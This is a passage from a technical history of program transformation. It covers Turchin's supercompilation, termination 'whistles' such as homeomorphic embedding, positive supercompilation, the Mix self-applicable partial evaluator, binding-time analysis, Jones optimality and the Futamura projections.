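Their rules can justify every step that a supercompiler takes, but they also allow many other steps, most of which Turchin's principle excludes. A supercompiler therefore cannot make improvements that depend on a law, such as associativity, that the program never uses as it runs.

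Turchin's further claim that the principle makes the problem of choosing rules irrelevant is too strong, because his own paper lists choices that remain. A supercompiler can explore one branch to the end or all of them in parallel. It can compare a new configuration only with its ancestors or also with configurations on other branches. It also needs some way to guarantee that the graph will be finite.

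### A version on which the method fails

In 1993 Turchin published a second program for the same task. Each function now collects its output in an extra argument and returns it at the end, as a programmer would do with a loop and a variable:

```
<F e.x>           = <Fb ([]) <Fa ([]) e.x>>

<Fa (e.y) a e.x>  = <Fa (e.y b) e.x>
<Fa (e.y) []>     = e.y

<Fb (e.y) b e.x>  = <Fb (e.y c) e.x>
<Fb (e.y) []>     = e.y
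```

Driving starts as before. Configuration [1] is `<F e.x>`, and it leads without a test to [2]. Fb cannot move, so Fa does, and if e.x begins with a, the result is [3]:

```
[2]  <Fb ([]) <Fa ([]) e.x>>
[3]  <Fb ([]) <Fa (b) e.x>>
```

In the earlier version, the b was outside Fa at this point, so Fb could read it. Here the b stays inside Fa until Fa has read the whole string, so Fb cannot take a step in [3] either. Further driving would put bb, bbb and so on inside Fa without ever reaching an instance of an earlier configuration.

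The supercompiler has to generalize. Configurations [2] and [3] differ only in the first argument of Fa, which is empty in one and b in the other, so a variable replaces it:

```
[2g]  <Fb ([]) <Fa (e.y) e.x>>
```

If e.x begins with a, driving [2g] gives the same expression with `e.y b` in place of `e.y`. That is a case of [2g], so the supercompiler folds. If e.x is empty, Fa returns its collected output, leaving `<Fb ([]) e.y>`. Fb then starts to move through e.y, its own first argument grows in the same way, and a second generalization leads to a second loop. With G and H as the names of the two loops, the residual program is

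```
<F e.x>          = <G ([]) e.x>

<G (e.y) a e.x>  = <G (e.y b) e.x>
<G (e.y) []>     = <H ([]) e.y>

<H (e.z) b e.y>  = <H (e.z c) e.y>
<H (e.z) []>     = e.z
```

G is Fa and H is Fb, except that G calls H when it finishes instead of returning its output to a waiting call. Turchin concluded that the result was exactly the algorithm he had started with.

Generalization lost the fact that Fa collects only b's. No Refal pattern describes exactly the strings made up only of b's, so that set is not a configuration. The narrowest pattern that covers all of them is a variable that matches any string, so H has to test every letter again. In the same 1993 paper, Turchin merged the two loops by hand, using a scheme in which an interpreter stands between the supercompiler and the program. When the supercompiler is applied directly, however, the result depends on which of two equivalent programs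 the programmer wrote.

Generalization did far less damage in the largest example of the 1986 paper. Turchin wrote an interpreter of about 70 lines in Refal for a small language with integer variables, conditions and loops, and supercompiled it with a factorial program as its fixed input. The supercompiler considered 44 configurations as possible functions and discarded all but ten, mostly through repeated generalization. The compiled program computed the factorial in a short loop of subtractions and multiplications, without analyzing the program text. It ran about 40 times faster than the factorial program had under the interpreter, and a small Lisp program gave a similar speedup. Whenever the compiled program stopped, it still assembled a list of the final values of all the variables, because the interpreter's definition required one.

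### Deciding when to stop

The quality of the result depends heavily on the whistle. If it comes too early, generalization discards useful information, but without it the supercompiler may never finish and produce a program. Nepeivoda (2016) points out in *Turchin's Relation for Call-by-Name Computations* that no test can always distinguish a branch that would end from one that would not. Designers therefore have to risk either driving forever or cutting off some branches that would have ended by themselves, and most choose the latter.

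Turchin's own whistle looked at the functions that were waiting for one another. The factorial, defined by fact(n + 1) = (n + 1) × fact(n), shows what it has to catch. Driving fact(n) without ever stopping gives

```
fact(n)
(n+1) * fact(n)
(n+2) * ((n+1) * fact(n))
...
```

where n always stands for what is still unknown. Turchin's test lists the names of the unfinished calls, beginning with the one now running, and ignores their arguments. For these three lines the lists are

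```
fact
fact, multiply
fact, multiply, multiply
```

The whistle blows if the later list is the earlier one with something inserted, and if the calls after the insertion have not changed in the meantime. This pattern suggests a loop that will keep inserting the same calls. The remedy, which Turchin called decomposition, is to separate the running call from the calls waiting for it. Here the supercompiler takes out fact(n), which folds back to the start, and treats the multiplication as a separate function.

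According to Nepeivoda, this was the first whistle that every infinite branch must eventually set off. Turchin's proof of this was only partly formal. Nepeivoda gives a formal proof for programs that run from the outside in, and had earlier given one for programs that run from the inside out.

### Positive supercompilation in Copenhagen

Turchin finished the 1986 paper during a semester at the University of Copenhagen, where Neil Jones had invited him. In the following decade Morten Heine Sørensen, Robert Glück and Jones, all in Copenhagen, reformulated supercompilation for a small functional language with simpler data than Refal's. This made it easier to compare supercompilation with better-known techniques.

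Sørensen and colleagues obtained driving by extending the rules of an ordinary interpreter. When the values a step needs are known, driving behaves exactly like the interpreter. When a test depends on an unknown variable, the interpreter cannot proceed, but driving writes the test into the new program and continues with each branch. If the variable x must be either an empty list or a list with a first element u, driving replaces x by the empty list throughout one branch and by u:x′ throughout the other, where x′ is the rest of the list.

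The positive supercompiler is so named because it keeps only positive information, meaning what a variable has turned out to be. If a test for x = A fails, Turchin's supercompiler also keeps the negative information that x is not A. The positive supercompiler discards it, which makes the rules much simpler.

Their 1996 paper folds only when two configurations are identical apart from the names of variables, and it does not generalize. As a result it may never finish. Take a function that removes the elements of its first argument one by one and then returns its second:

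```
f([], z)   = z
f(u:y, z)  = f(y, z)
```

If both arguments are the same unknown list, driving produces

```
f(x, x),   f(x, u:x),   f(x, u:v:x),   ...
```

with x standing each time for the part of the list not yet examined. Whatever driving finds out about the first argument also applies to the second, which grows at every step. Extra information has made the transformer less likely to stop.

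Sørensen and Glück solved this problem with a whistle from the theory of term rewriting, homeomorphic embedding. Roughly, one expression is embedded in another if deleting symbols from the second can produce the first. Glück and Sørensen define it by three rules. An expression s is embedded in t if

- both are variables, or
- s is embedded in one of the arguments of t, or
- s and t have the same outermost symbol, and each argument of s is embedded in the corresponding argument of t.

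Some of their examples, with the reasons added, are:

| First expression | Second expression | Embedded? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| c(b) | c(a(b)) | yes | Deleting a gives c(b). |
| d(b, b) | d(a(b), a(b)) | yes | Deleting both a's gives d(b, b). |
| a(c(b)) | c(a(b)) | no | The symbols are all there, but a is inside c. |
| a(c(b)) | a(a(a(b))) | no | There is no c. |

The whistle sounds when an earlier configuration is embedded in a new one. In the troublesome example, f(x, x) is embedded in f(x, u:x), since deleting "u:" leaves a variable in each argument position. The supercompiler then generalizes to f(x, y), which folds after one more step. The process now terminates, although it only reproduces the original function.

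Embedding guarantees termination because, as Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960, any infinite sequence of expressions built from finitely many symbols contains an expression that is embedded in a later one. Driving introduces new variables but no new functions or data symbols, and embedding treats all variables alike, so no branch can grow forever without triggering the whistle. Generalization cannot go on forever either, because replacing parts of an expression with variables soon leaves nothing to replace. A tree is finite if all its branches are finite and each point divides into finitely many branches. Glück and Sørensen could therefore state that their algorithm terminates on every program.

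They also discarded as little information as possible by generalizing two expressions to the most specific expression that covers both. For d(b, b) and d(a(b), a(b)), this is d(x, x), which preserves the fact that the two arguments are equal. Turchin's 1986 method for Refal was cruder. It compared two expressions from left to right and, where they differed, could replace the whole remaining subexpression with a single variable.

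The guarantee has a cost, which Turchin's two-pass example reveals. Written as trees, configurations [2] and [3] are

```
[2]  Fb(Fa(x))
[3]  Fb(b(Fa(x)))
```

and [2] is embedded in [3], because deleting b from the second gives the first. The whistle sounds one step before the fold that would have merged the two passes. The algorithm generalizes to Fb(y), transforms Fa and Fb separately, and returns the two-pass program.

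Glück and Sørensen describe a modification that avoids this. The supercompiler always drives a transient configuration further and uses the whistle only where the next step depends on an unknown value. Configuration [3] is transient, so driving continues to c(Fb(Fa(x))), and the inner part folds back to [2]. The reasoning is that a loop normally passes through at least one test. However, the modified algorithm may run forever on a program that contains a loop with no test, so it lacks the original version's unconditional proof of termination. Glück and Sørensen report that people working on partial evaluation consider this risk worth taking.

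A different whistle can also yield a better program. Nepeivoda compares embedding with Turchin's test on a program that counts how many times a number can be halved. Turchin's test produces a more efficient residual program, with three functions instead of four. Nepeivoda also proves that a supercompiler that stops only when both tests agree is still guaranteed to stop. Requiring both tests can make generalization more accurate.

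### What each method learns from a test

Philip Wadler's deforestation, which he presented in its standard form in 1990, also merges the two passes. It removes the lists and trees that one function builds only for another to take apart. Like supercompilation, it works from the outside in, but it does not replace a variable with what a test has revealed about it. Sørensen and colleagues show that this is the essential difference from positive supercompilation. If no variable occurs twice, either in the starting expression or on the right side of a definition, the two methods give identical results.

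The difference appears when a variable occurs twice. One of Turchin's examples from 1986 compares the string `* e.x` with the string `e.x *`, letter by letter. Suppose that e.x is not empty. The comparison can succeed only if e.x begins with an asterisk, so driving replaces e.x by `* e.x` in both places:

```
* * e.x   compared with   * e.x *
```

Removing the first asterisk from each side leaves the original equation, so the supercompiler folds. The program it outputs examines e.x once and returns true if every letter is an asterisk. The supercompiler has in effect proved that only strings of asterisks satisfy the equation. It could do so because it applied what it found about one occurrence of e.x to the other.

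Sørensen and colleagues used a more demanding test of whether a transformer can derive an efficient way to search a text. A simple search program compares the pattern with the text letter by letter. After a mismatch, it moves one letter along the text and starts the pattern again. Suppose the pattern is AAB and the text begins with AAA. The first two letters match but the third does not, so the program goes back to the second letter of the text and compares it again, although the earlier match already established that it is an A. An algorithm by Donald Knuth, James Morris and Vaughan Pratt (1977) avoids this repetition by working out from the pattern how far it can safely move.

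Given the simple program and the pattern AAB, a positive supercompiler produces nearly the same algorithm. By the time it reaches the mismatch, it has replaced the unknown text with A, A, an unknown letter s and an unknown remainder. When the simple program starts again at the second letter, that letter is already A in the configuration, so the supercompiler does the comparison itself. The new program's next comparison is between s and the second A of the pattern.

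The new program still has one flaw. If s is not an A, the pattern moves along again and its first A is compared with s, so the program tests whether s is an A immediately after finding that it is not. A positive supercompiler does not record the failed test, whereas Turchin's supercompiler does and removes the repetition. The extra tests add little work, since their number per letter of text does not grow with the length of the pattern. For any single pattern, the supercompiled program is only a constant factor faster than the simple one, but the simple program's work per letter may grow with the length of the pattern, while the supercompiled program's does not.

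Partial evaluation and deforestation both fail this test. They can build the pattern into the search program, but neither carries information about the text from one matching attempt to the next.

| Method | What it carries past a test on unknown data | Removes intermediate data? | Finds the efficient search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial evaluation | nothing new, only the values already known | generally not | no |
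| Deforestation | nothing new, only the values already known | yes | no |
| Positive supercompilation | what the data turned out to be | yes | yes, with some repeated tests |
| Turchin's supercompiler | also what the data turned out not to be | yes | yes |

These limits apply to the search program as it stands. Charles Consel and Olivier Danvy showed in 1989 that a partial evaluator can also produce the efficient search if someone first rewrites the program to record the letters it has matched. Sørensen and colleagues found that deforestation then succeeds too. The rewritten program is no faster than the original before transformation, but it explicitly tracks the information that a supercompiler would have collected. A more powerful transformer therefore saves the programmer some of the work of preparing the input.

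### Why a poor strategy does not give wrong answers

The rules above for when to fold, whistle and generalize are part of what Turchin called the strategy of a supercompiler. He separated the strategy from a core that consists of driving and a few service programs, such as a check that a generalization is correct. He expected the core to stay small and fixed, so that people could debug it thoroughly. The strategy would keep growing and changing, and might even include advice from a user, which could be mistaken. He argued that if the core is correct, any program the supercompiler produces will be equivalent to the original, even if the strategy contains errors.

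This is because a strategy can only choose among the moves that the core permits. Driving takes only steps that the program itself would take, and its branches together cover every case. The core allows an arrow back to an earlier configuration only if that configuration covers the later one, and a generalization must cover whatever it replaces. If a strategy generalizes too soon, the result may be the original program under new names, as in the version with collected output. If it never generalizes, the supercompiler may run forever and output nothing.

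Folding needs one further condition. If a supercompiler could draw an arrow from a configuration to itself before taking a step, it could "transform" any function into

```
<F e.x> = <F e.x>
```

which never returns anything. Turchin's definition of a self-sufficient graph rules this out by forbidding a circle made only of arrows back, so every loop has to contain at least one real step of the program. Folding is also the hardest part to justify rigorously. Sørensen and colleagues note that it is easy to prove each driving step correct, but that a proof including folding takes more work. They rely for it on a general technique that David Sands published in 1995.

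Turchin's supercompiler preserves equivalence in a slightly weaker sense. The new program gives the same answer as the old one wherever the old one gives an answer, but it may also give answers where the old one doesn't. This can happen because Refal runs programs from the inside out, while driving goes from the outside in. Suppose that `<K e.x>` always returns the word "done", and that the program calls `<K <Loop e.x>>`, where Loop never finishes. The original program runs forever. The supercompiler drives K first and, because K doesn't need its argument, outputs a program that returns "done". The positive supercompiler avoids this discrepancy because its programs run from the outside in both before and after transformation.

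A correct transformation can still make a program slower. Turchin's example is a function that makes three copies of its argument. If the argument is an unfinished call, driving from the outside in copies the call, and the new program computes the same thing three times. His remedy was to mark variables that a sentence duplicates and finish any calls inside them first. Sørensen and colleagues warn that without such a precaution, copying can turn a polynomial-time program into an exponential-time one. They set the problem aside as separate from the one they were studying.

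Turchin's division between core and strategy suits a program that is to transform itself, because a copy of the supercompiler produced under a bad strategy might be slow or large but would still transform programs correctly. Only the core would need to be free of errors, since a mistake there could pass into every copy.

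## Specializers applied to themselves, 1984 to 2012

Neil Jones and two students, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard, developed a specializer called Mix at the University of Copenhagen in 1984. It was the first program to turn interpreters into useful compilers by running on its own text, and it was much simpler than a supercompiler. Sestoft (1985) wrote in *The Structure of a Self-Applicable Partial Evaluator* that self-application was their goal.

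Unlike a supercompiler, Mix gains no information from tests on unknown data. Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard (1989) explain in *Mix* that they deliberately kept the design simple. More powerful transformations very often made self-application require far too much computation, because every refinement also adds to the text the specializer has to process.

### A year of failed versions

In November 1983 Søndergaard mentioned to Jones an article by Ershov on how a self-applicable specializer could produce compilers. Jones already had the article on his desk, and had learned after meeting Ershov that nobody had yet built a self-applicable specializer that did anything substantial. He hoped to demonstrate one at a conference in January 1984, but Sestoft and Søndergaard recall that it took until October.

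Self-application was harder than Kleene's theorem had made it look, because the specializer had to decide what to do with each function call. It could unfold the call, replacing it with the function's body, or leave it in the residual program. The early versions of Mix made this choice during specialization, using increasingly complicated rules. When the team ran these versions on their own text, the programs either never stopped or left most of the work undone. Sestoft once started a self-application, went to lunch, and returned to find that the residual program had filled the remaining 20 megabytes or so of the department's disk. The team began calling its designs TOUPE, for "Tomorrow's Outdated Useless Partial Evaluator".

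A self-applicable specializer must handle every construct that appears in its own text, so a small language saves work. The team's first language had no names for functions or variables, and writing in it was so awkward that it slowed their experiments. In the summer of 1984 they switched to a subset of Lisp with named functions and only nine kinds of expression.

### Why the generated compilers were so large

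Even a specializer that stops when applied to itself can produce an enormous compiler. Jones and his co-authors explain this with the Lisp operation `car`, which returns the first part of a pair. To simplify `(car e)`, a specializer first simplifies e to some expression e′, and then applies one of three rules:

| Form of e′ | Result |
|---|---|
| a known pair (a . b) | the constant a |
| an expression `(cons e1 e2)`, which builds a pair | e1 |
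| anything else | `(car e′)` |

An interpreter constantly uses `car` to take apart the program p it is running. In the first Futamura projection, ⟦mix⟧(int, p), the text of p is available, so the first rule applies and the `car` disappears.

In the second projection, ⟦mix⟧(mix, int), the outer copy of Mix specializes the inner one. The outer copy has the interpreter's text but not p, and the inner copy's choice among the three rules depends on p. The outer copy therefore has to write all three rules into the compiler for every `car` in the interpreter. But anyone who uses the compiler will supply p, so only the first rule will ever apply, and a single `car` would have been enough in each place.

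Nested operations make this much worse. e′ appears in several places in the rules for `car`, and if e is a `cdr` (which returns the second part of a pair), each of those places gets a full copy of the rules for `cdr`. With two places at each level, the rules for the innermost of ten nested operations would appear 512 times.

Sestoft and Søndergaard describe the same problem more generally. An interpreter has two inputs, the program and its data, and the interpreter's text doesn't indicate which will arrive first. A specializer applied to itself must therefore produce a "compiler" that would also work if the data came first and the program later. This unneeded generality takes up most of the output.

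### Binding-time analysis

The solution was to determine beforehand which values would be known. In the second half of 1984, the team began to mark each operation in a program as static if it depended only on the known input, or dynamic if it might depend on the rest of the input. Mix then followed these marks. The stage at which a value becomes available is its binding time, so the method that finds the marks is called binding-time analysis.

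The analysis starts by classifying the unknown inputs as dynamic and all other variables as static. Whenever a static variable could receive a value that depends on a dynamic one, the analysis reclassifies it as dynamic and checks the variables that depend on it. The process ends because there are finitely many variables and none becomes static again. For the power function f(n, x), with n known, the recursive calls pass on n/2 or n − 1, so n stays static. The tests on n are also static, and the multiplications are dynamic. The analysis never uses the value of n, so the same classifications apply to n = 5 and n = 500.

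With the marks, two rules for `car` replace the three. Mix carries out the operation if it is static and writes `(car e′)` if it is dynamic. The marks on the interpreter remove the bloat. They are part of the interpreter's text, so the outer copy of Mix has them even though it does not have p. Where the interpreter takes p apart, the outer copy finds a `car` marked static and puts a single `car` into the compiler.

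This reduces precision. Suppose an expression returns b if a is true and c otherwise, where a and b are static but c is dynamic. The analysis has to classify the whole expression as dynamic, although a specializer that looked at the actual value of a might find that the answer is b. In their 1993 book, Jones and colleagues call specializers "offline" if they follow marks made in advance and "online" if they decide as they go.

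Sometimes the programmer also has to rewrite the interpreter. Lisp interpreters traditionally store variables as a list of name-value pairs. The names come from the program p and are known, while the values come from the data and are not. Mix's analysis treated the list as a single item and classified all of it as dynamic, so the search for each name remained in the compiled program. Keeping the names and values in two parallel lists solves the problem.

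In the October 1984 version, users still had to mark by hand which calls to unfold. The team automated this during 1985 and 1986. Their rule unfolds a call if all its arguments are static, or if a function calls itself with a smaller part of a static argument and leaves its other static arguments unchanged. An interpreter makes the second kind of call whenever it moves from an expression to one of its parts, so the rule works well for compiling.

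### What Mix gained

The 1989 paper reports measurements for an interpreter of a tiny language with assignments, conditions and loops. The source program computes 5 to the fifth power very inefficiently, by listing all 3,125 sequences of five elements chosen from a set of five. The programs had these sizes:

| Program | Lines |
|---|---|
| source program | about 30 |
| compiled program | 36 |
| interpreter | 176 |
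| compiler | 303 |
| the part of Mix that specializes | 533 |
| compiler generator | 1,062 |

Each generated program is at most about twice as long as the program it came from. Without binding-time analysis, the compilers in the team's experiments were typically a hundred times larger, which would make this one about 30,000 lines long.

The next table gives the times in seconds, along with those that Jones and colleagues published in 1993 for a simpler specializer, which handles a language of assignments and jumps. They tested it on an interpreter for Turing machine programs. The times for Mix include marking programs and tidying up the output.

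| Task | Slower method | Faster method | Mix | Flow-chart specializer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run the source program | interpret it | run the compiled version | 21.82 / 2.70 = 8.1 | 0.085 / 0.010 = 8.5 |
| compile it | specialize the interpreter | use the compiler | 1.42 / 0.60 = 2.4 | 2.63 / 0.27 = 9.7 |
| produce the compiler | specialize the specializer to the interpreter | use the compiler generator | 15.68 / 7.12 = 2.2 | 28.90 / 3.37 = 8.6 |
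| produce the compiler generator | specialize the specializer to itself | use the compiler generator | 72.34 / 49.60 = 1.5 | 59.30 / 7.13 = 8.3 |

In the last three rows, the two methods produce identical texts, as the projections predict, and differ only in time. The first ratio for Mix understates the speedup from specialization because the compiled program spent 2.14 of its 2.70 seconds on garbage collection. If garbage collection were excluded from both times, the ratio would be 35.

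With the compiler generator already available, a user could produce the compiler, compile the source program and run it in 10.42 seconds, less than half the time the interpreter took for a single run. But producing the generator took 72.34 seconds and saved only 8.56 seconds on each compiler, so recovering that time would have taken nine compilers of this size. The time spent producing a compiler by self-application would have been recovered after 20 source programs, or nearly 50 if the user kept the marked interpreter instead of marking it again each time. These are modest numbers for a language in regular use. With Mix, each further level gained less than the one before, a decline that is much less evident with the flow-chart specializer.

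The generator also worked on programs other than interpreters. Hans Dybkjær, a student in Copenhagen, applied it to a general parser and obtained a parser generator. Over the next few years Jones's group and its collaborators built self-applicable specializers for larger languages, including subsets of Scheme, Prolog and C.

### Jones optimality

A speedup of eight times may be due to a good specializer or to a poor interpreter. In 1993 Jones and colleagues proposed a test that does not depend on the machine and depends less on the interpreter. It uses a self-interpreter, sint, which interprets the same language that it is written in. Specializing sint to a program p gives a program in that language again:

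p′ = ⟦s⟧(sint, p)

The specializer s passes if, for every program p and all data d, p′ takes no longer on d than p does, which means s has removed all the overhead of interpretation. Several specializers have passed with natural self-interpreters, each producing a p′ identical to p except for variable names and the order of some parts. The flow-chart specializer in the table narrowly fails.

Jones and colleagues called such a specializer "optimal", but Makholm (2000), in *On Jones-Optimal Specialization for Strongly Typed Languages*, proposed "Jones-optimal" instead, because a specializer can pass the test without being the best possible. It could even pass by returning p unchanged whenever its first input is sint, while doing nothing useful with any other program. A pass is therefore good evidence only if the specializer does not treat sint specially.

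Makholm also argued that no specializer for a strongly typed language can pass the test as first defined. A self-interpreter must handle numbers, lists and functions, but in a typed language its evaluation function can return only one type. The usual remedy is to tag each value, so that 5 becomes something like Num(5). The specialized program then still takes and returns tagged values, which the original program did not. Makholm proposed a corrected definition. *Typed and Jones Optimal Self-Applicable Partial Evaluation* (2018) presented the first self-applicable specializer that works on typed representations of programs and always produces correctly typed output. It performs the Futamura projections and is Jones-optimal.

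Rewriting programs first, as with the two parallel lists, cannot always make up for a weak specializer. Glück (2008) proved in *An investigation of Jones optimality and BTI-universal specializers* that a specializer that is not Jones-optimal remains strictly weaker than one that is, however extensive the rewriting.

### A stack of three interpreters

Jones optimality matters most when interpreters run interpreters. Suppose a machine runs language L0 directly. Interpreter A is an L0 program that runs L1 programs, B is an L1 program that runs L2 programs, and C is an L2 program that runs L3 programs. Each layer of interpretation slows execution by a factor of ten. Let p be an L3 program whose L0 equivalent would take one second.

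| Step | What runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| start | A runs B, which runs C, which runs p | 1,000 seconds |
| specialize A to B | B′ runs C, which runs p | 100 seconds |
| specialize B′ to C | C′ runs p | 10 seconds |
| specialize C′ to p | p′ | 1 second |

B′, C′ and p′ are all L0 programs, so one specializer for L0 is enough for the whole stack. Someone with many programs in L3 could stop at C′ and give it to the compiler generator, which would return a compiler from L3 to L0.

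The times hold only if each step removes a layer completely. Jones optimality guarantees this only for self-interpreters, so the guarantee would apply here only if all four languages were the same. If each step instead left a twofold slowdown, p′ would take 8 seconds.

Complete success brings the time back to one second and no lower. If the four languages are the same, p′ may be p itself. Jones optimality thus means that extra levels of interpretation need not slow a program down, which Turchin's staircase requires, but not that they improve it.

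Jesper Jørgensen's work is practical evidence that specializers can collapse such stacks. He began with an interpreter for denotational semantics, a mathematical notation for defining programming languages. He specialized it to the definition of a functional language similar to Miranda, which gave him an interpreter for that language, and then converted this interpreter into a compiler. According to Jones and colleagues, the compiled programs ran faster than those from a commercial Miranda compiler.

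### Past the third projection

The third projection, ⟦s⟧(s, s) = cogen, produces a compiler generator that can process any program in its input language. The specializer s is one such program, and when the compiler generator processes s, it returns its own text. Futamura pointed this out in 1983, and Mix was the first system to do this in practice, as its developers reported in 1985. The 49.60-second run in the table repeats this with a later version.

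Glück calls a compiler generator self-generating if ⟦cogen⟧ s = cogen for some specializer s. In 2009 he proved that the self-generating compiler generators are exactly those that the third projection produces.

In one direction, suppose that cogen comes from the third projection. By the specializer equation, ⟦⟦s⟧(p, x)⟧ y = ⟦p⟧(x, y). Putting s in place of p, x and y gives the second line below:

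```
cogen = ⟦s⟧(s, s)
      = ⟦⟦s⟧(s, s)⟧ s
      = ⟦cogen⟧ s
```

For the other direction, suppose that ⟦cogen⟧ s = cogen. Any compiler generator turns p into a generating extension, which turns x into a residual program, which turns y into ⟦p⟧(x, y). Using s for all three again gives the first line, and the assumption gives the rest:

```
⟦s⟧(s, s) = ⟦⟦⟦cogen⟧ s⟧ s⟧ s
          = ⟦⟦cogen⟧ s⟧ s
          = ⟦cogen⟧ s
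          = cogen
```

The proof does not depend on how well s specializes. Even a specializer that merely attaches the known input to the program yields a compiler generator that reproduces itself, so self-generation does not show that a specializer is powerful. It is still a useful check, because a compiler generator that should reproduce itself but returns a different text contains an error.

Futamura was willing to call this the fourth projection, but found a fifth "hardly imaginable since there is nothing left to specialize with respect to". Glück replied that the fourth projection is useful if the compiler generator receives a different specializer. Let s0 be the specializer that produced the existing generator and s1 a new one. Applying the generator to s1, and then each result to s1 again, gives a series:

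| Generator | Definition | Source of the residual programs | Source of the generating extensions | Source of the generator's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cogen000 | ⟦s0⟧(s0, s0) | s0 | s0 | s0 |
| cogen001 | ⟦s0⟧(s0, s1) | s1 | s0 | s0 |
| cogen011 | ⟦s0⟧(s1, s1) | s1 | s1 | s0 |
| cogen111 | ⟦s1⟧(s1, s1) | s1 | s1 | s1 |

After the first application, the residual programs are those that s1 would produce. After the second, the generating extensions are too, so cogen011 behaves exactly like cogen111, though its text may differ. Applying cogen111 to s1 yields cogen111 again. Glück credits Klimov and Romanenko (1987) with recognizing that Futamura's scheme can continue this way.

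The series lets people build a generator without running s1 on itself at the first step. For example, a specialist in a small language for one field could write a specializer for that language in Scheme, and an existing generator for Scheme would turn the specializer into a generator for the small language. The small language would not have to be suitable for writing specializers. Glück also compared running times and noted that the times of three separate steps add up, whereas the overheads of double self-application multiply. He estimated that the three steps are faster if a generator can produce itself more than three times as fast as double self-application can. The flow-chart specializer, with a ratio of 8.3, meets this condition, but Mix does not. He left the question of whether the scheme is practical to later experiments.

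Each generator in the series depends only on the last three specializers that went into it. This matters for Turchin's stairway because the series produces new generators only while someone supplies new specializers, and then starts to repeat earlier generators. The scheme can continue forever, but any further improvement has to come from outside it.

### Compiler generators written by hand

In the 1990s many researchers stopped producing compiler generators by self-application and wrote them directly, which binding-time analysis had made fairly easy. Once the power function is marked, its generating extension can be written almost mechanically by copying the static operations and putting quotation marks around the dynamic ones so that they become output. A program that does this to any marked program is a compiler generator. Sergei Romanenko, who had built a self-applicable specializer similar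 to Mix, reported in the title of a 1988 paper that a machine-made generator can have "a surprisingly natural and understandable structure", and people who understood that structure could write such a generator themselves.

*The Second Futamura Projection for Type-Directed Partial Evaluation* (Grobauer and Yang, 2000) attributes the change partly to typed languages. In a typed language, a specializer needs tags to represent every kind of known value, as a self-interpreter does. When the specializer is applied to itself, the operations that add and remove these tags often remain in the resulting compiler. A handwritten generator avoids this because its output computes directly with ordinary values. The generator can also leave the static computations to the language's existing compiler, whereas a self-applicable specializer must contain its own evaluator. Many specializers are also difficult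 to make self-applicable.

Grobauer and Yang emphasize that self-application still has one advantage. If a specializer is correct, so is every generator it produces from itself, whereas a handwritten generator needs its own proof. They achieved the second projection for type-directed partial evaluation, a method that runs a program on symbolic inputs and reconstructs the specialized program from its behaviour. The method's static computations take place inside the ML system, so there was no complete specializer text to specialize, and they had to reformulate the projection before they could derive a compiler for a small imperative language.

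Glück objects that handwritten generators give up the flexibility of combining different specializers. The move to writing generators by hand weakens the case for self-application as a source of progress, because in this case people could make the metasystem transition as well as the machine could, once they had seen what the result looked like.

### Online specializers

An online specializer can exploit values that binding-time analysis would have classified as unknown, so its residual programs may be better. The early failures with Mix suggested that such specializers were unsuitable for self-application, and in 2009 Glück wrote that none so far was fully self-applicable. His proposed alternative was to apply an offline specializer to an online one:

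gen = ⟦s_off⟧(s_on, p)

The offline specializer generates the generating extension gen, so gen avoids the bloat but still produces the same residual programs as the online specializer.

Glück's statement needs some qualification. The same paper lists Torben Mogensen's 1995 online specializer among the systems that save time when their compiler generators reproduce themselves. It was self-applicable, though only for the pure lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function. In 2012 Glück published a self-applicable online specializer for a flow-chart language with recursive calls. He carried out all three projections with it and reported generating extensions as efficient as those from offline specializers. Binding-time analysis was therefore the first successful way to keep generated compilers small, but not the only one.

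## Supercompiling an interpreter and the self-applicable supercompiler, 1989 to 2003

While Jones and his colleagues were producing compilers with deliberately simple specializers, Turchin looked for ways to add levels to his more powerful supercompiler. In 1993 he published a method that applies the supercompiler to an interpreter running a program, instead of to the program itself. He also wanted a supercompiler that could transform its own text. He and Glück reported experiments toward this in a 1989 technical report, and in 1996 Turchin, Andrei Nemytykh and Victoria Pinchuk presented what they described as the first self-applicable model.

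### An interpreter between the supercompiler and the program

In Turchin's notation, the 1993 method replaces the first of these chains with the second:

```
Scp > F > D
Scp > Int > F > D
```

The second chain has the same form as the first Futamura projection, but F is already a Refal program, so there is nothing to compile. If Int were an ordinary self-interpreter, removing all the overhead of interpretation would just return F. Turchin nevertheless reported that this "seemingly trivial" step allowed transformations that the supercompiler could not perform alone.

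The explanation is that Turchin's Int receives a description of every complete run F could make and picks out the one that fits the given input. It can search from the beginning of the runs, the end, or several places at once, whereas an ordinary interpreter carries out the steps of F in the order F prescribes.

When the supercompiler processes Int instead of processing F directly, it can compare and generalize sets of whole runs of F, which are the arguments of Int, rather than the arguments of F.

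### Every run as a formula

Turchin's main example is the two-loop program that defeated direct supercompilation, in which G turns a's into b's and H then turns the b's into c's. Every sentence of it has either a finished result or a single call on the right side. Turchin called programs of this form flat Refal. They have no nested calls, so each run is a simple chain of steps, and five kinds of step are enough for F. Step A is one pass of G, and step B is one pass of H. The input is x, while y holds the b's and z the c's:

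| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| start | y becomes the empty string |
| A | an a disappears from the front of x, and y gains a b |
| switch | x must be empty, and z becomes the empty string |
| B | a b disappears from the front of y, and z gains a c |
| end | y must be empty, and z is the result |

With a star for "any number of times, including none", one formula covers all the runs:

```
start A* switch B* end
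```

The formula also covers runs that can never happen. If A occurs once and B not at all, y still contains a b at the end, where it has to be empty. Only runs with equal numbers of A's and B's are possible. For the input aa, Int must reject every other combination and select

```
start A A switch B B end
```

which returns cc.

Int can simplify a run before it has the input. For instance, it can combine two A's in a row into one larger step that removes aa from x and adds bb to y. Turchin focused mainly on what he called clashes, in which one step sets a variable that a later step tests. Int resolves a clash by carrying out the test in advance, and each clash it resolves leaves less work for the new program.

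A starred loop has no fixed length, so Int first has to split off one pass. It can do so at either end:

```
A* = nothing, or A A*     (from the left)
A* = nothing, or A* A     (from the right)
```

Turchin's rule was to choose the end that produces a clash, then try to return the remainder to an earlier form. If that succeeds, the supercompiler above Int can fold.

Two kinds of variable occur in this process. The x in the table belongs to the text of F, and Int treats it as a piece of data. The unknown input is a variable of Int itself. Turchin wrote it as #x and called it a metavariable. Suppose that x holds #x and the next step needs an a at the front. Nobody can settle this test yet, so it goes into the new program as a condition on the input. (An implementation would keep the levels apart with metacode. Turchin used the # sign because it is easier to read.)

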